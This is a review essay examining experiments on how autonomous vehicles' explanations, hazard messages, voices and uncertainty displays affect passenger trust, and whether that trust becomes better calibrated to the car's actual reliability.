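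The car drifted across lane lines and sometimes braked or turned roughly. Riders who had a screen, with or without tones, made 18 comments about these faults. Riders who heard only tones made none, although they rode in the same car on the same road. Basantis suggests that riders with a screen can compare the drawn lane with the real one and notice the difference, and advises designers to be careful about how much detail they show.

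That advice may be backwards for calibrating trust. The screen drew riders' attention to a real weakness in the driving, and they trusted the car less, while the tones left them comfortable with the same weakness. Some of the loss of trust was unwarranted, because some complaints were about the scripted display, which lagged behind the car or showed a person in the wrong place. But a designer who removes every detail that makes riders uneasy will also remove details that would have helped them learn about the car's weaknesses.

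One comparison among the riders without messages suggests the opposite. Before the ride, Basantis's team told seven of them that the car would not follow the lane lines precisely, that the steering wheel made a noise and that they were on a closed research track. The other eight heard none of this. The seven reported feeling more comfort, trust and safety, so an honest warning about a flaw may make it less alarming. Knowing the track was closed to traffic would also have relaxed them, and the study can't separate the two effects.

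On the sixth and last ride, an inflatable pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The car did not stop, and neither the screen nor the tones reported the pedestrian. The riders had a stop button within reach, and those with displays could also have noticed the missing report. One of the 37 riders pressed the button. The car hit the dummy at about 10 mph.

Usable video existed for 17 riders. Of the six who had only a screen, five showed no reaction before the impact, and Basantis notes that riders with screens spent most of that time staring at them. Three of the five riders without messages showed no reaction either, so the screen cannot take all the blame. Some participants said later that they thought the button was for emergencies inside the car, and a balloon on a test track does not call for the same urgency as a person. Even so, four earlier rides with messages that mostly matched the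 road did not prepare people to act when one was missing. (The first ride had been silent for everyone.)

Speech, unlike tones, can give the reason for a car's action. *Exploring the Role of Predictability in Fostering Passenger Trust in Autonomous Ride-Hailing* (Yuan, 2025) tested this with interfaces modelled on Apollo Go, the Chinese robotaxi service. Nineteen people aged 18 to 34 sat as passengers in a static simulator with a 15-inch screen for the road and a tablet for the car's display. Yuan compared a stylised map seen from above, a realistic first-person view, and the same realistic view with spoken reasons such as "Turning left to avoid pedestrians".

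Average mental demand, on an 11-point scale, was 3.95 with the map, 5.63 with the realistic view and 3.53 with the realistic view plus speech. Adding speech to the realistic view lowered demand by about 0.9 standard deviations (*p* = 0.011). According to the paper's abstract, the realistic view reduced mental load compared with the map, but these figures show an increase (*p* = 0.026). Speech roughly offset the extra demand of the realistic view, leaving it about as demanding as the map.

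Yuan also concludes that speech increased trust, but bases this on interviews, not a trust questionnaire. Participants said that the spoken reasons helped them anticipate the car's next move. This is useful evidence about their understanding, but it doesn't measure how much they trusted the car.

In a master's thesis at Delft, Avgousti gave 36 people the same kind of explanation in virtual reality, either by voice or as text. Trust was 0.25 points higher with voice, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.88, so the experiment could not show which format produced more trust. The two groups made similar use of buttons that let them alert the car or intervene.

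### What riders want to hear

Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, varied how much information the car gave by audio. Whether such messages calibrate trust or only comfort riders matters most to blind passengers, who cannot check "pedestrian ahead" by looking at the street and won't notice a pedestrian the car leaves out unless somebody tells them.

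The 35 participants, 12 of whom had a visual impairment, each watched or listened to three online videos of about six minutes, in the role of passengers in a car without a steering wheel. The version with the least information contained only what the researchers called safety-relevant signals. The middle version added sounds and speech about the car's manoeuvres and the progress of the journey, including a road closure and an accident ahead. The fullest version also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination.

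On a scale from 1 to 5, trust was 3.10 with the least information, 3.97 with the middle amount and 3.94 with the most. Perceived safety also varied with the amount of information overall, but no two versions differed significantly. The study had no silent version, so it compares only different amounts of information.

It is unclear how much of the rise in trust came from hazard messages. The researchers say the safety-relevant minimum includes warning signals, but they list the sound for a sudden stop for pedestrians among the additions. Most of the added speech was about the route, the traffic and the arrival time. A passenger might reasonably trust a car more when it keeps her informed about the journey, even if she learns nothing new about its ability to detect people.

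After the videos, participants rated how useful each kind of information was, from 1 to 5:

| Information | Visually impaired | Sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen events, such as an accident | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Pedestrians crossing | 4.33 | 4.52 |
| Start and end of the journey | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| The car's manoeuvres | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| Route | 4.00 | 4.35 |
| Surroundings | 3.50 | 3.74 |
| Landmarks | 3.33 | 3.87 |

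Both groups put unexpected events and pedestrians near the top and landmarks at or near the bottom. By contrast, 12 of the 20 requests for more information from Basantis's riders without messages were for turn signals or some other notice of which way the car was about to go. None of the seven kinds of information in the table covers situations that are difficult for the car, such as pedestrians in the dark, so the ratings don't show whether passengers would want to hear about them.

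Extra messages also have drawbacks. Speech competes with conversation, and a passenger who misses a sentence can't look back at it. Participants with visual impairments rated the fullest version as less practical than the middle one. One asked for a way to switch off the sightseeing commentary, while another, who was blind, wanted the car to report more, including its speed and how much of the journey was complete. Colley and colleagues conclude that passengers should be able to adjust how much the car reports.

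Sounds for pedestrians and turns made one sighted participant more anxious, because when a pedestrian was in view and no sound came promptly, the participant worried that the car had not detected the pedestrian. An operator could prevent some of this worry by explaining which pedestrians the car reports, but none of the experiments here tested whether passengers who know the rule interpret silence more accurately.

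### When the car always drives well

Except on Basantis's last ride, the cars in these experiments handled every event safely. Du and colleagues designed every event so that the car would take "unexpected but reasonable actions". In the study of spoken information, the car drove around a road closure and past an accident without difficulty.

If a car never fails, the right level of trust is close to the top of the scale. A passenger whose trust rises from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 is therefore better calibrated, even if it rose only because the overlay was more attractive or the voice was pleasant. To distinguish messages that calibrate trust from those that just soothe passengers, an experiment needs a car that sometimes drives badly, however large its sample.

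Comparing messages with silence doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the voice. Du and colleagues' silent drive had neither, so a car that spoke calmly seven seconds before each manoeuvre without giving a reason might have gained some of the same trust. The late explanations are a partial control, because they used the same voice and gained little trust, but a calm voice may also increase trust more before a manoeuvre than after it.

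Basantis came closest to the necessary design, since groups with and without displays all rode in the car when it failed and ran over an inflatable pedestrian. Unsurprisingly, their trust fell sharply afterwards. The main comparison between displays left out the ratings from that ride. Even if included, those ratings could not have shown whether the messages helped anyone foresee the failure, because the riders filled in their questionnaires after the impact.

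## Experiments with wrong, vague or empty messages

Some researchers have kept the car's driving good while making its messages wrong, vague or empty. If riders weigh the content of a message, wrong messages should lower their trust and empty ones should have little effect on it. The content should hardly matter if riders mainly like hearing a voice.

### Vague wording that hides mistakes

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) asked whether passengers are better off not knowing about a car's minor recognition errors. A car may mistake a van for a bus and still drive past it safely. Engineers want to know about the error, but telling a passenger could frighten her needlessly. The team expected passengers to feel safer when vague messages hid such errors.

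The 39 participants, aged 18 to 59, sat in a driving seat wearing virtual-reality headsets and took three rides of about four minutes each through a simulated city. They were passengers in a Level 4 car and could not take over. A voice announced objects ahead and gave reasons for the car's actions. On every ride, the car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions.

On one ride the voice used only broad words. It called a pedestrian a "road user", anything else that moved a "vehicle", and a traffic light of any colour a "traffic sign". On another ride the voice was specific, but 1 of its 22 messages wrongly called a car a van. The researchers based this error rate of about 5 per cent on published results for recognition software. On the remaining ride the voice was just as specific, but 12 of its 24 messages were wrong. For example, it called a pedestrian a cyclist, and at a green light it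 announced that the car was moving because the light was switched off.

All of these errors were misclassifications that the researchers wrote into the messages. Nobody experienced a miss, the error that messages are worst at revealing. In a real car, broad words would not hide every misclassification. Under the researchers' rules, software that mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist would announce a "vehicle" instead of a "road user". The researchers edited the messages in the vague ride so that no error showed, so that ride shows the most that broad words could hide.

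After each ride, participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7. During the ride, they could press a button whenever the car's decision or its explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. The averages were:

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
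| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Riders felt no safer or less anxious when vague wording hid the errors than when the messages revealed them at the realistic rate. With only 39 people, the experiment can't prove that the two rides felt equally safe. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings gives a margin of error of about half a point either way, so vague wording might have a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

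When half the messages were wrong, riders were more anxious than on the vague ride (*p* = 0.003) or the ride with one error (*p* = 0.01), and they pressed the button more often than on either. They also felt less safe than on the ride with one error (*p* = 0.017). Average perceived safety was lower than on the vague ride by almost as much, but that difference was not significant in the researchers' test, which compares how each person ranked the rides.

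The wish to take over followed a different pattern and was lowest on the vague ride, significantly below the ride with 12 errors (*p* = 0.017). The two specific rides did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.61), and Omeiza and colleagues conclude that exposing more errors does not make passengers want control more. The riders' comments cast some doubt on this, since seven people mentioned wanting to take over after the ride with 12 errors, compared with two after each of the other rides. The low score on the vague ride is the only hint in these results that vague wording keeps people passive. Such passivity would matter little in a passenger who has no brake pedal, but it would be a serious drawback in a driver who has to supervise the car.

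Most riders noticed the errors. After the ride with 12 errors, 25 people commented that the explanations were implausible, compared with 3 after the ride with one error and 5 after the vague ride. The vague messages irritated some people. Six found them unintelligible, five complained that they were vague, and one wanted to hear whether the light was red or green. Five others found them reassuring. One rider wrote that with general words it felt "like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", because the explanations were correct.

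The evidence supports the opposite of what that rider concluded. A broad word is right more often because it is less specific, just as someone who calls every creature in a zoo "an animal" will never be wrong.

Another rider wanted to look at the buildings on the ride with 12 errors but felt obliged to keep checking on the car. The eye-tracking data may show the same thing. The team compared each rider's gaze with that of a researcher who watched the lane and the objects that mattered to the car. On average, riders' gaze was closest to the researcher's on the ride with 12 errors and furthest from it on the ride with one error (*p* < 0.001). Omeiza and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their discussion, but their averages contradict it. People may have watched the road when the messages were unreliable and looked around when they were good, which would be sensible.

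However, each kind of message came with its own route through the city, so the scenery could also explain where riders looked. The routes may have affected the ratings too. Five riders complained of aggressive manoeuvres after the ride with 12 errors, but only one did after the ride with vague messages. Either the route with the errors was rougher, or the wrong messages made similar driving seem worse.

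### What one error in twenty-two reveals

Suppose a passenger wants to know whether her car misclassifies 5 per cent of the things it announces or 50 per cent, and suppose each message is wrong independently of the others. She hears 22 specific messages and notices one error. The probability of exactly one error is

- 22 × 0.05 × 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.37 in the better car
- 22 × 0.5 × 0.5²¹ ≈ 0.000005 in the worse car

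Her experience is therefore about 71,000 times as likely in the better car as in the worse one. This number is called a likelihood ratio, and she should multiply her earlier odds by it. Even if she began the ride thinking the odds were 100 to 1 that she was in the worse car, she should end it thinking they are about 700 to 1 that she is in the better one.

The rider can learn which car she is probably in before the ride ends. Each correct message is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely in the better car, and each wrong message is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 times as likely in the worse one. If she starts with even odds, five correct messages in a row raise the probability that she is in the better car to 96 per cent. At the pace of the ride with one error, five messages take about a minute.

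Vague messages remove this evidence. If the wording hides every misclassification, the passenger hears no errors in either car, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ride should not change her opinion. If she trusts the car more because none of its messages was wrong, she is treating as evidence something that would have happened in either car.

Omeiza and colleagues' ratings of perceived safety can be arranged to compare a good perception system with a poor one. The vague messages would have sounded the same with either system, so their rating belongs in both columns:

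| | 5% errors | 50% errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague messages | 4.89 | 4.89 | 0 |
| Specific messages | 4.93 | 3.86 | 1.07 |

The messages left riders' sense of safety about the same when the perception system was good and lowered it when the system was poor, which is the pattern to expect from messages that calibrate trust. Riders took only one vague ride, so one of the four numbers is inferred. That inference holds only because the simulated errors never affected the driving. A real car that misclassified half of what it detected would probably drive badly, and passengers would learn something from that even without messages.

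The comparison of 5 and 50 per cent also makes the messages seem more informative than they usually are. If the worse car misclassifies 10 per cent of objects instead of 50, the probability of exactly one error in 22 messages is 0.24, against 0.37 in the better car. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.6, which should hardly change the passenger's mind. Errors also tend to cluster. A car that mislabels one unusual delivery tricycle will probably mislabel the next, so 22 messages can provide much less evidence than 22 independent checks. An attentive passenger can thus use specific messages to recognise a terrible perception system quickly, but can't tell a good system from a mediocre one on a short ride.

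### Identical driving with wrong explanations

Kaufman and colleagues showed people the same drive with different explanations, which avoided the problem of different routes. Their 232 participants in the United States had an average age of 23.6, and about three-quarters were women. They watched simulated clips of 10 to 30 seconds on their own computers. The clips showed ordinary manoeuvres such as parking, as well as emergencies, including a pedestrian jumping into the road and a car losing grip on a wet motorway. The researchers analysed 24 of the 27 scenes they made, excluding those in which the driving turned out to be imperfect.

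Each person saw nine scenes three times each: with an accurate explanation, with a wrong reason, and with both the action and the reason wrong. The car spoke the explanation and showed it on the dashboard. In a scene where the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The version with a wrong reason replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist, and the version with both errors also replaced "Braking" with "Merging right".

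Participants rated the car from 0 to 10 after every clip, and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control themselves:

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

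Every step down in the table was significant (*p* < 0.001), and the order was much the same from scene to scene. A wrong reason lowered people's satisfaction with the explanation, and it lowered their confidence in the driving by nearly half as much, although the car drove in exactly the same way.

Seeing each scene three times probably had two opposite effects. People could easily compare the explanations and spot the wrong ones, which may have exaggerated the differences. They could also notice that the driving never changed, which should have kept their confidence in the driving steady.

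Kaufman and colleagues also sorted the wrong descriptions of the car's action by what would have happened if the car had acted on them. When the result would have been a crash, confidence in the driving was a further 0.45 points lower (*p* < 0.05). Comfort was 0.38 points lower, which fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07), and the choice to rely on the car did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that reliance had little room to fall because so few people were willing to rely on the car after any such error.

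Participants were less comfortable and less willing to rely on the car in scenes they rated as more dangerous, whatever explanation the car gave. They were more willing to rely on it in scenes they rated as harder to drive, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in the harder scenes and less in the more dangerous ones, where people were already uneasy and may have had less comfort to lose.

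Afterwards, participants rated how much various factors had influenced their decisions to rely on the car. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave 3.96 to the accuracy of the stated action, 3.91 to the accuracy of the reason, and 3.49 to the car's driving ability. The driving was good in every clip, so it gave participants no reason to choose differently between clips, while the explanations kept changing. The ratings therefore don't show that passengers care more about explanations than about driving.

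The errors damaged trust in the car on the screen, but not in autonomous vehicles in general. Kaufman and colleagues measured general trust before and after the experiment and found no overall change, though participants felt that they understood the vehicles' decisions less well than before. They seem to have attributed the errors to this car or this clip, which reflects well on their judgment.

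These results seem more negative than those of Omeiza and colleagues, whose riders felt as safe when one message in 22 was wrong as when they could detect no errors. The difference is probably due to the number of messages people heard. Viewers of Kaufman's clips heard only one explanation before rating the car, while passengers on Omeiza's longer ride could weigh one wrong label against 21 correct messages. Occasional mistakes may therefore do little harm to a system that reports what it detects, provided that passengers have also heard it give correct messages.

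### Whether a wrong message should lower trust

If only the wording was at fault, the viewers who lost confidence in the driving made a mistake. The researchers scripted the explanations without a perception system, and the car braked for the pedestrian every time, so it deserved the same confidence after "cyclist" as after "pedestrian". Viewers already had too little confidence in a car that drove flawlessly, and the wrong messages lowered it further. A passenger who reacts this way to a faulty text generator may stop using a safe service. Kaufman and colleagues also warn that users of a Level 3 car who lose trust for this reason could take over at a bad moment and cause an accident.

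But viewers could not tell from a clip that only the wording was wrong. If the message and the steering depend on the same perception output, a wrong label reflects a perception error that could also affect how the car drives at the next junction. Whether they do depends on how the car produces its messages, which passengers rarely know.

A passenger can reasonably ignore a wrong message only if she is almost sure that it is unrelated to how well the car drives, because even a slight suspicion of poor perception should greatly raise her estimate of how often the car makes mistakes. Suppose that a car with sound perception mishandles 1 junction in 10,000, and a car with poor perception 1 in 100. If she is certain that the message is only a wording fault, her estimate should stay at 1 in 10,000. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it reveals poor perception, her estimate becomes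 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance, it becomes about 1 in 200.

The good driving in the clips is also weak evidence about the car's perception. With these invented rates, the car with poor perception would get through nine junctions without trouble 91 per cent of the time, and the sound car 99.9 per cent of the time, so a viewer learns very little from nine flawless drives about which car it is. A wrong label can easily be stronger evidence, so perfect-looking driving does not by itself make the drop in confidence irrational.

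The extra loss of confidence after a wrong action is harder to justify. When a car announces that it is merging while it visibly brakes, the most likely explanation is that the text doesn't match what the controls are doing, which would be a reason to ignore the text. Someone who took the message as the car's actual plan would conclude, more alarmingly, that the car had planned to merge and something else had stopped it. The further drop after errors that would have caused a crash fits this interpretation, but it also fits a simpler one, that a frightening sentence makes people feel worse about everything connected with it.

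Research on other software suggests that people sometimes rely too much on explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or did not. When the explanations made little sense, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. They could check its answers directly, so they had less reason than Kaufman's viewers to judge it by its explanations.

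In a thesis at the University of Twente, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust in a classifier, but that meaningful ones did not trick people into trusting a bad classifier. If hazard messages worked the same way, an operator could not use them to make riders trust a poor car. But the comparison holds only where people can see the failures. People can see a bad classifier's wrong answers, while a robotaxi with a rare but dangerous fault may drive a given passenger for years without trouble.

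Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could show separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, so that passengers don't blame one for the other's faults. They add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Using such an indicator to tell passengers to ignore wrong labels would be honest in a car whose labels come from a separate text generator, but in a car that steers by those labels, it would lead riders to dismiss one of the few warnings they get.

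They also recommend that operators use explanations they are confident are accurate, or perhaps none at all. Neither their study nor that of Omeiza and colleagues can support giving no explanations, because neither included a silent car. The ratings show that accurate messages did better than wrong ones, but not whether accurate messages raised trust relative to a silent car, wrong ones lowered it, or both. A car that gets 1 label in 22 wrong could still leave its passengers better informed than a silent one.

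### Reasons with no content

A placebic explanation, such as "slowing down because the situation requires it", has the form of a reason but carries no information, so the passenger cannot check it as they could a wrong message. The term comes from "placebo", and the idea from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes how a researcher asked 120 people at the copier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said she had to make copies, which is true of anyone at a copier.

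Eiband and colleagues tested whether software could get the same benefit. They gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calories and how certain it was. The other ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

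Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten with placebic explanations and all ten with real ones. Six people with real explanations agreed strongly, compared with three with placebic ones, so the content may have added to their trust. But eight people in each group were satisfied that the explanations had the right scope and content.

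The explanations also seemed to affect what people chose. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The placebic text was not quite empty, so this result doesn't clearly show an empty reason overriding a known preference. The text told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", since the algorithm had calculated it. The reason was circular, but the claim about the result was new information, and all four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother.

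Each group had ten people, and Eiband and colleagues present the figures as a tendency, without significance tests. The experiment also involved a lunch menu, which is very different from riding in a car. The researchers discuss an earlier researcher's worry that companies could use empty explanations as "a psychological tool to soothe users". They also see a legitimate use for such explanations as placeholders until a system has enough data to give a real reason.

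In other experiments, people did not accept every plausible reason. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI prediction. Some saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its answer. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave these explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to stick to their own intuition. People have opinions about songs, so they may have read the explanation as an argument and found it weak, whereas users of the nutrition app had less basis for disagreeing.

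People may examine a reason more closely when more is at stake. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts that Langer's team found people accepted uninformative excuses more readily when the inconvenience was small. The team proposed that people consider an explanation's content carefully only when something prompts them to. Otherwise, an empty reason may satisfy them, though they notice when none is given.

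In a robotaxi, this would mean a stock phrase works best on a smooth ride, when the passenger is half listening and has little to worry about. After a hard stop she has a reason to pay attention, and "the situation requires it" may annoy her more than silence would. This is a guess, since none of these experiments gave an empty reason to someone in a car. Omeiza's vague messages come closest, though one like "vehicle ahead" still carries some information, and riders were divided about them.

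Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a baseline for future experiments. In a driving study, the car would deliver these in the same voice and at the same moments as accurate messages, but they would name no hazard. Most experiments with accurate messages lacked this control.

### Voices that match the listener

Even when a message has content, part of its effect can come from the voice that delivers it. The University of Michigan's *Sound familiar?* (2025) reports an online experiment where more than 300 American drivers watched six short videos of an automated car in different places. The car explained its actions aloud, and viewers rated their trust after each video. They trusted the car more when its voice matched their gender.

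The match raised affective trust, an emotional bond with the car, as one might expect from a familiar-sounding voice. It also raised cognitive trust, the belief that the car is smart and reliable. A voice of similar age mainly strengthened the emotional bond.

Gender stereotypes also played a part. *Finding the Right Voice* (Zhang, Yang and Robert, 2023), the same team's earlier plan for research on this question, describes measuring them by asking participants whether they saw the car more as a "driving assistant", a role stereotypically assigned to women, or a "driving supervisor", one assigned to men. In the published results, a voice that matched both the listener's gender and the stereotype raised both kinds of trust. A voice that matched only the listener's gender mainly raised affective trust. The researchers warn that designers who exploit this could reinforce the stereotypes, and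 suggest letting users choose the voice, or using gender-neutral voices or non-human sounds.

A voice's gender doesn't affect whether a car can detect a cyclist. Suppose a man and a woman share a robotaxi that speaks in a male voice, and he ends up thinking the car is more reliable than she thinks it is. They heard the same messages and felt the same braking, so at least one of them is wrong about the car. Both could be wrong, and the experiment can't show who is closer because it measured how much people trusted the car, not how much trust it deserved.

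Whether a friendlier voice improves calibration depends on how much people trusted the car to begin with. Kaufman's viewers rated their confidence in a car that drove perfectly at about 5 out of 10, so a friendlier voice might have brought their trust closer to the car's actual performance. The same voice would presumably also raise trust in a car that drove worse. Zhang and colleagues could not test this with the videos they planned, because the car in them always responds appropriately.

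## Experiments that vary the vehicle's reliability or show its uncertainty

Kaufman and colleagues varied the explanations but not the driving, so the car deserved the same trust in every clip. A more direct test of calibration also varies the system's reliability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as the typical method, in which researchers vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much people rely on it. Trust counts as calibrated when the tool's trustworthiness causes it.

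A driver may trust her car less because a dashboard light has turned red, whether or not the car has become less reliable. Her trust then matches the car's ability only as closely as the light does, so it matters what makes the light turn red.

### Where the confidence value comes from

Recognition software typically gives each detected object a score for every type it knows. A formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If an object scores 4 as a pedestrian, 1 as a cyclist and 0 as a traffic cone, the software raises e to each score, which gives about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, then divides each result by their total of 58.3. "Pedestrian" gets 94 per cent, and the other two types share the rest.

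The formula does not guarantee that these percentages are accurate. They are accurate only if, for example, about 94 in every 100 objects labelled with 94 per cent confidence have the right label. Neural networks often give percentages that are too high. Engineers can reduce this error by dividing all the scores by a constant before applying the formula. They choose the constant by checking the results on a separate set of labelled images. Dividing by 2 here lowers "pedestrian" from 94 to 74 per cent.

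The correction works for objects like those in the engineers' images. It may do little for a person in an inflatable dinosaur costume, because the formula must divide 100 per cent among the types of object the software can recognise. If the costume looks slightly like a traffic cone and nothing like the other types, the software may label the person a cone with 94 per cent confidence.

A miss can be even harder to spot. Suppose the display shows the average confidence for all detected objects, and the system has detected three cars at 95 per cent each. If it also detects a cyclist at 30 per cent, the average drops to 79 per cent and the display may turn amber. If it misses the cyclist completely, the average stays at 95 per cent, so the display is more reassuring even though the system has detected less.

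Designers can partly avoid this by measuring the conditions instead of the objects. Fog scatters a lidar's laser pulses whether or not a cyclist is in it, so a display that responds to fog can warn that the vehicle is more likely to miss something. The display can't identify what the vehicle has missed, and it won't respond to a strange obstacle on a clear day.

### Turning the value into a signal

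The designer then has to choose a signal that people can read. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of drawing the predicted paths of other vehicles, including a cone that widened as the prediction became less certain. In an online study with 280 people, colour conveyed uncertainty best. The team preferred drawings to percentages partly because earlier research suggested that people misread percentages in cars. In a sorting task in Kunze's doctoral thesis, people consistently ranked changes of hue and animated signals from low to high uncertainty.

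A passenger who knows that amber is worse than green still doesn't know how bad amber is. It could mean one mistake in every ten junctions or one in every ten thousand, and she would need experience or an explanation to learn which.

In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 people in virtual reality played pedestrians who met a car that displayed its confidence. They viewed the car more favourably when the displayed confidence was higher. That is reasonable if the confidence is accurate, but they would presumably view an overconfident car just as favourably.

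### Two displays from 2013

Two driving-simulator experiments from 2013 found opposite effects on trust when drivers were shown the system's uncertainty. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed an unsure-looking cartoon face on the instrument panel in unclear situations. One group had this symbol and another did not, and both groups drove with a more reliable and a less reliable system while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also seemed more aware of the situation and knew more about the system's fallibility, yet they trusted the system more.

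Helldin et al. (2013) used seven bars, like the signal bars on a phone, to show how well the car could cope as the weather changed. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars could spend longer on other tasks than drivers without them, and still took over from the car faster. But Colley and colleagues note that the drivers with the bars trusted the automation less.

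The designs may explain the difference. Beller's face appeared only in unclear situations, so its absence could reassure drivers the rest of the time, while Helldin's bars were a constant reminder that the system had limits. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* that the bars may have lowered trust because they did not show why the system was uncertain.

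Neither change in average trust is evidence of calibration by itself. Taking over faster and watching the road more are good for safety, but a driver who has become nervous everywhere would do both. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that people need to recognise when a system is more or less reliable and adjust how much they rely on it.

Helldin's drivers may have calibrated their trust. They looked away for longer but took over faster, perhaps because they relaxed when the bars were full and paid attention when the bars dropped. Beller's experiment was designed in a way that allowed a direct test of calibration, because it tested each level of reliability with and without the symbol. However, its main finding on trust is that participants rated the system with the symbol higher, which could also happen if the symbol only soothed them.

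### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues tested whether trust changes with conditions during a drive. Their 34 participants sat in a simulated Level 3 car, which drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet. Fog changed visibility in four steps, from about 1,000 metres down to 91. One of the experiment's two versions added an instrument-panel display that showed the car's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat. The heartbeat ran at 50 beats a minute in clear air and 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red when the rate rose.

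During the drive, the experimenter repeatedly asked participants how much they trusted the car to drive safely, as a percentage. In the group with the heartbeat, ratings fell as the fog thickened, while in the group without it they did not vary with visibility (*p* < 0.001 for the difference). The heartbeat did not significantly raise trust in clear conditions. Trust therefore had better resolution with the heartbeat, which distinguishes calibration from comfort.

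Behaviour changed too. When the fog was thickest, people with the heartbeat moved about 22 percentage points of their viewing time away from the tablet, while the other group's attention did not change significantly. The car then asked everyone to take over because a stopped vehicle was blocking the lane:

| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
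| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first response | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

Only the first two differences were significant. Drivers with the heartbeat reacted about as quickly as the others but kept a larger safety margin and swerved less, probably because they already knew more about the traffic around them.

Drivers without the display could see the fog, yet they reported about the same trust as in clear air. They could see 91 metres of road, which a car at 70 mph covers in less than three seconds. Seeing bad conditions through the window was evidently not enough to make them think about the car's sensors.

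When giving their ratings, some participants may simply have converted the number on the display, which changed with the fog, into the number the experimenter asked for. The results for gaze and takeovers are harder to explain this way. The heartbeat was also perfectly accurate, because the researchers linked it directly to the visibility. An actual car would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and drivers might follow a wrong estimate just as closely.

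Participants with the heartbeat display spent 12 per cent of their viewing time on it before the takeover, reported more effort, and solved fewer search tasks even in clear air. They particularly disliked having to check it constantly. Kunze (2017) had warned in *Enhancing driving safety* that drivers could miss changes on the instrument panel because it needs constant checking. Colley and colleagues describe how Kunze's team later used a light strip and a vibrating seat, which leave the driver free to watch the road. Giving each function its own uncertainty signal would make trust more specific but, according to Kunze's thesis, could add to drivers' workload.

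### An agent that was wrong a third of the time

Without an uncertainty display to warn them before anything goes wrong, people have to learn how reliable a system is from its mistakes. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, studied this with 30 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car with a small talking robot beside them. For 15 drivers, everything the robot said was accurate. For the other 15, one in three pieces of information about an event was wrong.

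Each of the 30 drivers drove twice. On the first drive, the robot announced what was happening and why. On the second, a different robot announced only what was happening, and drivers could ask for more, though nine never did.

The drivers noticed the errors and rated the unreliable robot as less accurate (4.87 out of 7, against 5.73 for the reliable one). Their trust ratings did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.17), but with 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. When the robot asked them to take over, drivers with the unreliable robot took 2.45 seconds, compared with 1.54 for the others (*p* = 0.037). Taylor and colleagues suggest that the slower drivers were checking the road before acting, which is reasonable but delayed their takeover by almost a second.

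Drivers could also refuse to take over, and they refused the unreliable robot more often than the reliable one on the second drive (*p* = 0.035) but not on the first (*p* = 0.63). Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research that fits this conclusion, in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and, when the AI was wrong, performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

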